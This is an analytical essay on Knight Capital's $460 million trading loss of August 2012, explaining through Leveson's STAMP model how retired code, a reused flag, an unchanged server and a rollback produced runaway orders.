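# Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss: how STAMP classifies it and what it implies for rolling out AI safeguards

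## How an order router works and what STAMP means by control

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker and market maker, lost more than $460 million after its order router, the program that passed its orders to the stock exchanges, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. One of the router's eight servers still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a reused setting switched that code on. It is open to argument what kind of accident this was. In STAMP (the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's model of how accidents happen, the router can be seen either as a device that carried out sound orders wrongly or as a controller that issued unsafe orders of its own.

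### Parent orders and child orders

Knight made money from shares in two ways. As a broker, it took orders from customers, including other brokers passing on small investors' trades, and looked for someone to trade with. As a market maker, it quoted prices at which it would buy or sell shares itself, and earned the small gap between the two prices. Market making was the larger business, bringing in $187.4 million of the firm's $341.3 million revenue in the last quarter of 2011 (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

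Knight was big enough for its mistakes to move prices. The main public record of the case is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order setting out the findings of the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the order, Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about ten percent of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. Its router, SMARS, accounted for roughly one percent or more of the total.

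A router is necessary because a company's shares trade in many places at once. A customer who wants 1,000 shares may find 300 on offer at one exchange, 200 at another, and the rest only as new sellers turn up. SMARS received the customer's order (the parent order) from other parts of Knight's trading platform, then sent one or more smaller orders (child orders) to outside trading venues, depending on how many shares were available there.

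A router might fill a parent order to buy 1,000 shares by sending ten child orders of 100 shares each, about the average size of Knight's executions on 1 August. Each time a venue executes a child order, it sends back a report, and the router subtracts the executed shares from the number left to buy. After the first report 900 shares remain, and after the tenth none do. If Q is the size of the parent order and E is the number of shares executed so far, the remainder is Q − E, and the router should send no new child orders once it reaches zero.

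That rule is slightly too simple because reports take time to arrive. Suppose the router has sent all ten child orders and received reports on six. The remainder is 400, but four child orders for 400 shares are still waiting at the venues, and any further order could buy too much. So a carefully designed router also tracks W, the number of shares in outstanding child orders, and sends a new child order of size c only if E + W + c is at most Q.

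Suppose that E stays at zero however many reports come in. Each execution takes 100 shares out of W and adds nothing to E, so the test always allows another child order, even after the first ten have filled the parent order. The customer still gets 1,000 shares. The broker owns the rest, and has to pay for them and then sell them at whatever price it can get. At ten child orders a second, the router sends 27,000 child orders in 45 minutes. If they all execute, they produce 2.7 million shares from a parent order for 1,000. The exchange has little reason to object, since each child order on its own is an ordinary request for 100 shares.

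### Servers, flags and versions

A server is a computer that does work for other computers on a network. SMARS ran on eight servers, which shared the incoming orders. Code deployment means putting a new version of a program on the servers that do the live work. For SMARS, a technician had to copy the new code to each server.

A flag is a setting carried with an order that selects which piece of code will handle it. Its effect depends on the code installed on the server that receives it, so two servers with different versions of the code can receive the same flag, set to "yes", and do quite different things.

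In a staged rollout, a firm introduces a change to some of its servers or users before the rest. Knight did this in the last days of July 2012, placing the new code on a few SMARS servers at a time. Staging limits the damage a fault in the new version can do before somebody notices it. But old and new versions run side by side during the rollout, so any message that could reach either version has to be safe under both.

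A rollback returns a program to its earlier version and is a natural first response when a new version seems to misbehave. It restores only the old code, so if other parts of the system have since changed and now send flags or data that the old code reads differently, the rollback can create a combination that nobody has ever run.

### The control loop

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines an accident as an unplanned and undesired loss, and explicitly includes financial losses. She criticises older accident models for explaining accidents as chains of failures, each causing the next, which leads engineers to focus on making parts more reliable. The basic unit in STAMP is the safety constraint, a limit on how the system may behave. A loss happens when the system fails to enforce a constraint, whether or not anything has broken.

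Enforcing a safety constraint requires a control loop, and a household thermostat is a simple example. The thermostat is the controller. Its process model, the equivalent of a person's beliefs, contains little more than the current temperature, the desired temperature, and a rule about how heating affects the room. If the model shows 17 degrees and the setting is 20, the thermostat issues a command to heat. A relay, the actuator, closes the circuit, and the heater warms the room, which is the controlled process. A temperature sensor supplies feedback that updates the model, and at 20 degrees the thermostat issues a command to stop. A safety constraint for this system might be that the room never goes above 30 degrees.

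Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that any control loop must meet. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of teaching slides, attributes accidents to breaches of these conditions.

A safety constraint can easily be violated without any component failing. If someone moves a thermostat's sensor into a cold corridor, the sensor still measures correctly and the thermostat still follows its rule, but the room overheats because the thermostat's process model now describes the corridor. If the sensor is back in the room but the relay is welded shut, the room also overheats, because the heater stays on even though the thermostat correctly commands it to stop. Someone in the room could not tell the two cases apart, but they need different repairs, so STAMP's list of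 control flaws separates unsafe commands from appropriate commands that are not carried out.

Most of Leveson's examples come from aerospace. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, was supposed to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs during the descent shook the sensors enough to produce a false signal. The software's process model then wrongly placed the craft on the ground, and the software shut down the engines. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to Leveson and Thomas (2018). The sensors had behaved as their makers expected, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signal.

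A controller also always works from slightly old information, because an actuator may respond late, the process may take time to change, and a sensor may report only at intervals. This delay hardly matters in a living room, but in electronic trading it can determine the size of the loss, especially when the controller is a person watching a screen. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), published almost two years before Knight's loss, gives an example in which a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and staff take two minutes to detect it. By then it has entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

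### Loops on top of loops

Most real systems have several control loops, which Leveson arranges in levels. Each level sets constraints for the level below and receives feedback from it. The levels run from the physical process at the bottom through the automated controllers, the people who operate them, their managers, and the company's leadership, up to regulators and the legislature. A manager needs a process model just as a thermostat does, but the model covers different things. In Leveson's example, an oil refinery's manager has to know what state the safety equipment is in and whether staff follow the safety rules. The oil company's chief executive needs less detail about each refinery but has to understand the company as a whole.

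A second stack, beside the one for daily operation, covers the people who design, build and test the system. They can also be wrong about what is going on. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar military satellite, which followed from a typing error in the data loaded into its launcher's control software. Each group of developers thought another was testing the software with the actual data, but nobody was.

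In share trading, the regulators' level includes the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 so that brokers with direct access to the exchanges would control the risks of that access to themselves, other firms and the financial system. According to the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a compliance guide for small firms, brokers must have controls reasonably designed to limit their financial exposure, by stopping orders that appear erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits, and to ensure that they meet the regulatory requirements for market access. The rule was in force when Knight made its loss, and the SEC later found that Knight had violated it. FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, still devotes a section to the rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

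"Controller" and "actuator" are roles, so when control loops are stacked, a component can have one role towards the level above and another towards the level below. Leveson and Thomas, in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, give the example of aircraft automation, which receives commands from the pilots and sends its own to the aircraft's physical systems. They also warn that an arrow in a diagram from a controller to the thing it controls means only that a channel for commands exists, not that anything will obey them.

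SMARS was in the same middle position. To the rest of Knight's trading platform, it was an actuator that received parent orders as commands and carried them out. In relation to the market, it looks much more like a controller. Its goal was to complete the parent order without exceeding it, and it could act by sending child orders. To stop at the right point, it needed reports of executions and a running count of the shares still to buy, which STAMP calls feedback and a process model.

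In the 1,000-share example, an analyst can treat the parent order as the command, in which case the command was proper but its execution was faulty. If the analyst instead treats the router's child orders as commands, the eleventh was unsafe, and the router issued it while its process model still showed 1,000 shares to buy. This choice affects where to look for a missing control, because a check on the parent order alone would pass a customer's order for 1,000 shares.

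## 2003 to July 2012: retired code, a reused flag and one server left unchanged

The SMARS function that failed to count its executed shares was called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003, broke it by accident in 2005, and meant to delete it in July 2012.

### Power Peg and the moved counter

The fullest description of Power Peg comes from *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling that draws on public sources and, at second or third hand, on people who worked at Knight. In this account, market makers used Power Peg to hold a share at a chosen price. SMARS placed an order at that price, and each time someone traded with it, SMARS placed another. It stopped only when the market maker cancelled or the running count of shares traded reached a limit, which was very large. The SEC describes the limit as the size of the parent order.

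When Knight gave up Power Peg in 2003, it chose to leave the code on its live servers, where an order carrying the right flag would still run it. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight did most of what a careful firm does when it retires a feature. It marked the flag as obsolete, moved users to other order types and changed the default settings of the software that sent orders to SMARS. But some of the Power Peg code was tangled with code that Knight still needed, and nobody removed it. Removing tangled code can break something, so leaving it may have looked like the cautious choice. From then on, Power Peg stayed off only because no other program set its flag.

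In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the sequence of SMARS code, partly because it wanted to use the function in another application. The SEC's order gives this reason in a paragraph that the engineer John Allspaw skips in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. He complains there that the order gives no motive for the move, which makes it hard to see why Knight's engineers thought it safe. Programmers often make changes like this, but this one disabled the count inside Power Peg, and Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

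A few lines of pseudocode show the effect. They are an illustration, not Knight's code, and they assume that each child order executes before the next count. Before the move, the loop might have looked like this:

```
filled = 0
while filled < parent_quantity:
    send_child_order(100)
    filled = count_executed_shares()
```

With a parent order for 1,000 shares, the loop ends after the tenth pass. Now move the count to an earlier point:

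```
filled = count_executed_shares()
while filled < parent_quantity:
    send_child_order(100)
```

The count now runs once, before the router has sent anything, and gives zero. It stays below 1,000 on every pass, so the loop never ends. The counting function still works, so an engineer who tested it alone would find nothing wrong. The SEC does not explain exactly how the move broke Knight's count, so this is only one way it could have happened. In control-loop terms, the router still had a rule for stopping but no longer received the feedback required to apply it.

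Knight may have had a warning in 2005. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says that the automated tests for Power Peg began to fail during that year's changes, and that the developers deleted them because nobody used the function any more. The SEC says only that Knight did not retest Power Peg. If the account of the tests is right, the developers acted as though Power Peg had been removed, although the code was still there.

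J. R. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013), calls the untested change of 2005 the biggest of Knight's failures, ahead of leaving the code in place in 2003 and the missing second check in 2012. There is a good case for this ranking, because if the count had still worked, a server that ran Power Peg by mistake would have handled a customer's order by an obsolete method but stopped once the order was filled.

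### The October 2011 loss and the control reviews

The broken count did no harm for seven years because Power Peg never ran. During that time, Knight lost money in another accident involving something left over in a live system, and it reviewed its trading controls several times.

In October 2011, Knight used made-up data in a weekend test of its disaster recovery. When trading began on Monday morning, its Lead Market Making desk was still using the test data to generate automatic quotes. Other traders could deal at those prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. In STAMP's terms, the quoting system's process model did not match the real market.

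According to the SEC, Knight afterwards restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after it received an execution, and added a check of the test data to a disaster recovery checklist. These were sensible repairs to that system. The second change controlled the system's own behaviour, and a similar control might have been useful elsewhere. But Knight did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or why. It also had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

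Allspaw objects that picking out past events as missed warnings is textbook hindsight bias. The objection is fair if the claim is that the October loss should have led Knight to examine Power Peg, because people investigating test data on a market-making desk had little reason to look at a retired function in the order router. The SEC's criticism is easier to defend, because Knight did not need to know about Power Peg to ask what would happen if one of its systems started sending bad orders.

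Brokers had to comply with the first parts of the market access rule from 14 July 2011, and Knight's compliance department began an assessment before that date with staff from the business and technology units. They largely listed the controls that Knight already had, confirmed that these worked as intended, and concluded that they satisfied the rule. A review of this kind can reveal a broken control but has no obvious way to reveal a missing one. The staff did not consider what might go wrong inside SMARS or what the consequences would be.

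The rule also required a written description of Knight's controls, and Knight's drafts were incomplete. A September 2011 draft left out the Electronic Trading Group, a large source of Knight's orders. A revised draft in January 2012 included parts of that group's work but left out the Lead Market Making desk, which had lost the $7.5 million. Knight did not add the desk until July 2012, nine months after the loss.

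In August 2011 Knight adopted written procedures for regular reviews. Some were incomplete, and staff disagreed about whether they required evaluating the controls or only confirming that the controls existed. The procedure for testing whether the controls were reasonable covered only certain types of control. It did not require anyone to evaluate controls against duplicate orders, or against orders that would take the whole firm past a preset capital limit. Reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the written description before they could evaluate anything.

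In the reviews that followed, the reviewers did not consider whether Knight needed controls in case SMARS malfunctioned, or controls on deploying code and on unused code left on servers. Knight had checks against erroneous orders in the systems that passed orders to SMARS, and the reviewers in effect treated the router as an actuator that would correctly carry out whatever had passed those checks.

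Varma thinks this was normal because code that receives its input only from other code does not usually repeat earlier checks, just as each routine in a system does not recheck a customer's password. The comparison holds for errors in the router's input, but not for surplus child orders that the router itself creates.

### The Retail Liquidity Program and the reused flag

Power Peg came back into use because of a new service at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the Retail Liquidity Program. By 2012 about a third of trading in NYSE-listed shares took place away from the exchange, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). Much of the small investors' business went to firms such as Knight, which paid brokers for the orders. The exchange designed the program partly to win this business back.

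The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012), which approved the program, describes how it would work. Suppose the best public offer to sell a share is $20.00. A participating trading firm can place a hidden offer at least a tenth of a cent better, say at $19.999. The exchange then publishes a signal that a better selling price is available, without showing the price or the number of shares. A broker with a small investor's order to buy 1,000 shares can send it to trade against the hidden offer, saving the investor a dollar.

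To qualify, an order had to originate with a natural person rather than a trading algorithm. The exchange would execute it at once and cancel any remainder. A broker could limit an order to the hidden offers, let it also trade with ordinary orders at the exchange, or let it go on to other markets as well. Mondo Visione's *NYSE Euronext to Launch Retail Liquidity Program* reported that the exchange's parent company was aiming at retail brokers and the intermediaries that served them, and Knight was one of those intermediaries. The program competed with Knight's own business, but customers of the brokers that sent Knight orders could use it, and Knight changed its systems so that they could take part.

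NYSE published technical specifications for the program in October 2011, in *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Orders* (2011), and promised testing details and exact dates later. In February 2012 the SEC opened proceedings on whether to reject the program, and did not approve it until 3 July. NYSE's *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012), a notice of 17 July, set the start for 1 August. So Knight had the specifications for nine months before the start, but could be sure the program would go ahead for only about four weeks. This may have rushed the work, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

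SMARS needed new code to handle the retail orders and a way to recognise them. Knight's developers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. They intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that an order with the flag set to "yes" would run the new code instead.

The SEC gives no reason for reusing the flag, but *The Knight Capital Disaster* offers one. Other programs sent orders to SMARS in a compact format that stored each flag as a single bit in a field of fixed size. All the bits were taken, so an engineer reused one that belonged to a retired function. A larger field would presumably have meant changing every program that wrote or read these messages. The account deserves some caution because it wrongly describes the Retail Liquidity Program as a new business of Knight's own, but its explanation of the flag fits the SEC's findings.

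During the changeover, the same flag could have two quite different effects:

| Server | Code on the server | Effect of the flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Updated | New retail code, with Power Peg deleted | The server handles the order under the Retail Liquidity Program |
| Unchanged | Power Peg, with its count disabled | The server sends child orders and does not stop when the parent order is full |

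The programs that sent orders used the flag with its new meaning, while an unchanged server still acted on the old one. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes without the matching change in the parts that depend on it. If the developers had used a brand-new flag, an old server would probably have ignored it or rejected the order, which would have inconvenienced the customer but not started Power Peg. Because they reused an old flag, Knight had to update every server before the first flagged order arrived.

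### The staged deployment

Knight began its staged installation of the new code on 27 July 2012, a Friday. Only three trading days remained before the program started on the following Wednesday. (Knight's own quarterly report, as quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), put the installation on 1 August itself. The SEC's dates are more specific and come from its later investigation.)

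During those days a technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Accounts differ on how this happened. No second technician reviewed the work, and nobody at Knight noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the new code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a review, and no written procedures at all for developing and deploying SMARS code, although other groups in the firm had them. It also had no written rule on the use of retired code, such as a requirement to test such code after a change like the one in 2005.

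The SEC says that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. Allspaw replies that reviews do not guarantee safety, and asks what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code. The question matters because a second technician who relied on the same misleading sign of success might have made the same mistake. Still, the check was unusually simple, since someone only had to look at which version each of the eight servers held.

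Several days of staged deployment did not reveal the problem, probably because no stage tested the new behaviour with live eligible orders. This is an inference from the dates, as the program did not exist until 1 August and there were no such orders to send before then. According to its notice, the exchange would also accept retail investors' orders under the program only after a share had opened for trading.

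The days from 27 July could therefore show that the new code did not disturb Knight's ordinary business, but not what a flagged order would do. Without the flag, an order would not trigger Power Peg on the eighth server, so that server would have looked as healthy as the other seven. In a staged rollout, engineers tend to watch the machines that have the new version and compare them with the old ones, which they assume to be safe. Here the updated servers were fine, and the hazard was an old server that would soon receive a new kind of order.

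Test orders could have revealed the unchanged server. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says that Knight sent some to one live server, and that the test succeeded because this server had the new code. If Knight picked the server at random, the test had a one in eight chance of finding the fault. Testing k different servers would have found it with probability k/8, so Knight could be certain of finding it only by testing all eight.

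Knight installed the code in stages, but orders carrying the flag would start going to all eight servers on the same morning, 1 August.

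## 1 August 2012: the 45 minutes and the rollback that made it worse

### The 97 emails

Orders that qualified for the Retail Liquidity Program reached SMARS well before the stock market opened at 9:30 a.m. New York time, because some customers wanted to trade in the early session. At about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's internal systems began sending automatic emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff.

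Nobody acted on the emails. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed messages of this type as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. The wording may also have obscured the problem, because someone who remembered that Knight gave up Power Peg in 2003 could have taken "Power Peg disabled" as good news. It took some knowledge of the router to see that no order should have tried to use Power Peg at all.

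The SEC does not explain why Power Peg was "disabled" at 8:01 but ran freely at 9:30. Perhaps the old code worked only in regular trading hours, so an early order produced an error and a later one produced a stream of child orders.

The SEC traces the emails to the missed server and argues that a procedure for including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss. Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to update the server or disconnect it. The emails could also have helped after the opening, because they named the function causing the trouble, but nobody used them to find the fault.

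### The eighth server

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the retail orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer count executed shares, and kept sending child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's order handling system had registered that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

The surplus trades belonged to Knight. If a parent order was to sell, SMARS kept selling shares that Knight did not own. This left Knight with a short position, meaning that it had to obtain the shares later to deliver them. US rules require a broker to mark such orders as short sales and to have reasonable grounds to believe that it can borrow the shares. Knight had done neither, so the SEC later found that it had broken the short-selling rules as well as the market access rule.

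The surge in trading took some time to build. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, compared the exchange's trading volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent higher in the first minute and 116 percent higher by the third. The gap was widest at 9:58, when volume was six times greater, and it had nearly closed by 10:15. These figures cover all stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, although the problem affected only about 150 of them.

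### Why nothing stopped the orders

Knight's checks for erroneous orders ran before orders reached SMARS, so they covered only the customers' orders, which were fine. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS if it behaved strangely.

One control did apply to child orders. When SMARS received a parent order to buy, it capped the price at 9.5 percent above the best offer in the market at that moment, so for a share offered at $20.00 it would pay no more than $21.90. For sales, it set a floor 9.5 percent below the best bid. But the cap did not cover orders that Knight received before the opening and intended for the exchange's opening auction, and the SEC says the orders that triggered Power Peg were of this kind. Even if the cap had covered them, SMARS could still have bought any number of shares at prices up to the cap.

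The surplus shares went into the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. The account was a sensible place to look for a runaway router, and Knight had set a $2 million limit on its gross position (long plus short). But the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group when their losses exceeded a limit.

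That left the people watching PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, which displayed positions after the trades had happened. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account at the opening. PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so a viewer had to know that the account's limit was $2 million to realise that Knight had passed it. When trading was heavy, PMON also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. In STAMP's terms, the human controllers received feedback that was late, partly wrong and hard to trace to a cause.

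The exchange's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said that it contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. An unnamed source in Fox Business' *Did Weak Controls Contribute to Knight's Trading Loss?* said that the exchange could have halted all of Knight's orders but didn't because many of them were legitimate. The same source said that no single person at Knight was in charge of dealing with the problem, which added to the confusion. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

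Other traders found the delay hard to understand, since trading firms usually have a "kill switch", a command that stops their trading at once. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Runaway programs were fairly common. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), based on interviews the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago conducted across the industry, reports that two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, and every exchange, had experienced at least one. Its list of controls that might have contained Knight's loss includes the kill switch, a limit on the number of orders a firm can send in a given period, and limits on positions and losses during the day.

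### The rollback

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. They went through eight sets of software before finding it, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. The new retail code was an obvious possible cause because it was handling real retail orders for the first time that morning. In one attempt to stop the trouble, staff removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

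Before the rollback, a flagged order started Power Peg only if it went to the eighth server. Removing the new code returned the other seven to the earlier version of SMARS, which still contained Power Peg with its broken count. The programs that sent orders to SMARS still set the flag to "yes" for retail orders, so a flagged order would now start Power Peg on any server it reached. The rollback did not change the eighth server, which had never had the new code.

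The rollback could make things worse quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight flagged orders arrive each minute, one at each of the eight servers. Before the rollback, one of these orders starts Power Peg each minute and never finishes, so after ten minutes ten are running at once, each sending child orders without end. After the rollback, all eight orders start Power Peg each minute, so ten minutes later 90 are running.

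Knight also told its market-making customers to send their orders in exchange-listed shares elsewhere, according to a company statement in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. This would have reduced the number of new parent orders but could not stop the ones Power Peg was already working on.

The share of the loss caused by the rollback is unknown. The SEC says the rollback made the problem worse by causing additional incoming orders to start Power Peg, but it doesn't say when the rollback happened or how many orders were involved. Trading volume kept growing relative to normal until 9:58, which would fit a rollback some time before then, but a single server with a growing number of unfinished orders could produce the same pattern. The SEC also says Knight received the 212 parent orders behind the loss before the market opened, which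 is hard to reconcile with its account of the rollback, since the rollback must have happened after the opening. Some of those orders may still have been waiting to enter SMARS, or the SEC's description may be imprecise.

The flow stopped after about 45 minutes. Fox Business reported that this took action by both Knight and the exchange.

### The scale of the trading

From those 212 parent orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders. They produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, a gross position of $6.65 billion. Dividing these totals gives an idea of the pace:

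| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executions per second | 4 million ÷ 2,700 seconds | About 1,500 |
| Executions per parent order | 4 million ÷ 212 | About 19,000 |
| Shares traded per parent order | 397 million ÷ 212 | About 1.9 million |
| Gross position compared with the 33 Account's limit | $6.65 billion ÷ $2 million | About 3,300 times |
| Eventual loss per minute of trading | $460 million ÷ 45 | About $10 million |

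On average, the gross position grew by nearly $2.5 million a second. It grew more slowly at first, but an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would probably still have triggered within the first minute.

According to the SEC's findings, Power Peg had no fixed multiplier, and the number of executions depended on how long it ran. Bloomberg News had earlier reported, citing anonymous sources about two weeks after the event, that the old software multiplied trades by one thousand.

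### From $440 million to $461 million

Knight had to get rid of the position, and most of the loss became final when it did. The long and short sides were nearly equal, so a general rise or fall in the market would have done little harm, but Knight's own orders had moved the prices of the individual stocks. According to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), the buying pushed many prices up, and Knight then had to sell the overvalued shares for less than it had paid. With a short position, the selling pushes the price down, and the shares then have to be bought back for more. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares Knight had accumulated, but at a discount. The final loss was about seven percent of the gross position.

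On 2 August, Knight announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million (statement quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*, 2012). Many accounts still use this figure, but in October 2013 the SEC put the loss at more than $460 million.

Knight's own accounts explain most of the difference. In its third-quarter results, published on 17 October 2012, Knight Capital Group (2012) raised its figure for the trading loss to $457.6 million and added $3.5 million in related professional fees, for a total of $461.1 million. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, also puts the realised loss at about $457.6 million. It is unclear why the loss was $17.6 million higher than first estimated. The SEC does not break down its figure of "more than $460 million", but that figure is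 consistent with the total including fees.

These sums do not include the $143 million by which Knight wrote down goodwill and other intangible assets in the same quarter. Most of the write-down was in its business with institutional investors, where customers had pulled back after the accident.

### Share prices and cancelled trades

In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20 percent of the trading during the 45 minutes and contributed to price moves of more than five percent. In 37 of these, Knight accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than ten percent. The most extreme case was Wizzard Software, a small company. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak report in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that its shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and went as high as $14.76. Other investors who traded that morning got better or worse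 prices than they otherwise would have, depending on which side of Knight's orders they were on.

Knight would have lost much less if the exchange had cancelled the mistaken trades. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 symbols but cancelled trades in only six, including Wizzard, according to The Trade, an industry magazine. Its rule was to cancel trades at least 30 percent away from the price at the start of trading, which for Wizzard meant trades at $4.68 or more. A purchase at $4.60 stood, although it was nearly 28 percent above the starting price.

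The rule was strict because of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes and the exchanges afterwards voided many trades. Market makers complained that not knowing which trades would stand had kept them from trading. Regulators then set clearer limits on voiding trades. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's notice, said that these rules had given the market certainty on 1 August. She said that new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp move, had also helped to limit the damage.

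Knight asked the SEC for an exception and did not get one, according to an Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News (2012). Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he respected the decision but would have liked more flexibility, because the trades were errors by any definition. They were errors, but the people who traded with Knight had done so at a publicly available price and might already have made further trades based on it. Cancelling all the trades would have passed part of Knight's loss on to them.

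### The rescue and the merger with Getco

Knight could not easily absorb a loss of this size. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), its second-quarter report, shows cash of about $365 million and equity of about $1.5 billion at the end of June. It also reports that the accident had raised substantial doubt about whether the company could stay in business. Knight's shares fell from $10.33 at the close on 31 July to $2.58 two days later, dropping 32 percent on 1 August and another 63 percent on 2 August.

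TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E\*Trade, three online brokers that sent small investors' orders to Knight, also stopped doing so for a time. Knight could not earn back its losses without customers, so it needed to restore their confidence as well as find money. On Friday it obtained emergency financing that kept it open for the day, and TD Ameritrade and Scottrade resumed sending orders. E\*Trade followed on Monday.

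On that Monday, 6 August, six firms put $400 million into Knight: the investment banks Jefferies and Stephens, the private equity firm Blackstone, the automated trading firm Getco, and the brokers Stifel and TD Ameritrade. In return they received preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Converting them would add about 266.7 million shares to the roughly 98 million that already existed and give the investors about 73 percent of the company. A sale this large normally requires a shareholder vote, but Knight avoided one by telling the New York Stock Exchange that its survival was at stake.

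Knight and the SEC describe Knight's finances that week differently. Brokers must hold a minimum of net capital, roughly the part of their worth that they could quickly turn into cash. Knight reported that its brokerage subsidiaries had met this requirement at all times, while the SEC's order mentions "significant net capital problems". The two statements may be compatible, because the SEC did not charge Knight with breaking the net capital rule.

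Within weeks Knight had regained most of its lost share of market making. It would have made a small profit in the third quarter without the trading loss, related costs and write-downs. On 1 July 2013 it merged with Getco, one of its six rescuers, to form KCG Holdings, and the brokerage that had run SMARS became a subsidiary of KCG.

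## August 2012 to October 2013: how regulators and engineers explained the loss

### The SEC roundtable

The week after the loss, the SEC announced a public meeting on the technology behind share trading, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC to Host Tech-Focused Rountable*. The meeting took place in Washington on 2 October 2012. The SEC (2012) agenda covered preventing errors in the morning and responding to them in the afternoon. Most of the panelists came from exchanges, brokers and trading firms. Leveson, who developed STAMP, sat on the morning panel as a professor of aeronautics at MIT. Jonathan Ross, the technology chief of Getco, was on the same panel. Getco had invested in Knight two months earlier.

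In *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*, SEC chairman Schapiro blamed Knight's loss and two botched share launches from the same year on "basic technology 101 issues". In one launch, the exchange BATS was trying to list its own shares when its new auction software went into an infinite loop. In the other, Nasdaq's software kept recalculating Facebook's opening price because cancellations kept arriving before it could finish. Schapiro acknowledged that the race to bring products to market may compete with careful testing. She also said that preventing an error was better than limiting its harm.

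Leveson was much less hopeful about prevention. In testimony quoted by Allspaw on Kitchen Soap, she said that no amount of effort produces perfect software. Her example was the Space Shuttle, whose software she reviewed in 1992 as chair of a committee. NASA was spending $100 million a year on that software and employing, in her view, the smartest engineers in the world, but the committee still found gaps that worried it. According to the committee's report (National Academy of Sciences, 1993), about $3.2 million of the yearly spending paid for an independent check of the flight software. NASA was planning to drop that check, and the committee's first task was to consider whether it should.

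She also told the SEC that in many accidents "each individual component worked exactly the way it was expected to work", and that the surprise came from how they interacted. This fits Knight only in part, because Power Peg's count was broken, but the flagged orders and the eighth server would have caused trouble only in combination.

If software will always have errors, something outside the software has to contain them. Leveson wanted strong regulation to be part of that, as it is in aviation. *How To Test Your Software To Avoid Technical Glitches* (2013), a blog post that appears to reproduce a trade-press report, quotes her as saying, "You cannot build an unsinkable ship or unfailable software." In the same post, Ross recommends small, frequent changes and several overlapping risk controls that each examine a system independently. Knight's checks also overlapped, but nearly all of them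 ran before orders reached SMARS, so they could not catch errors that SMARS introduced.

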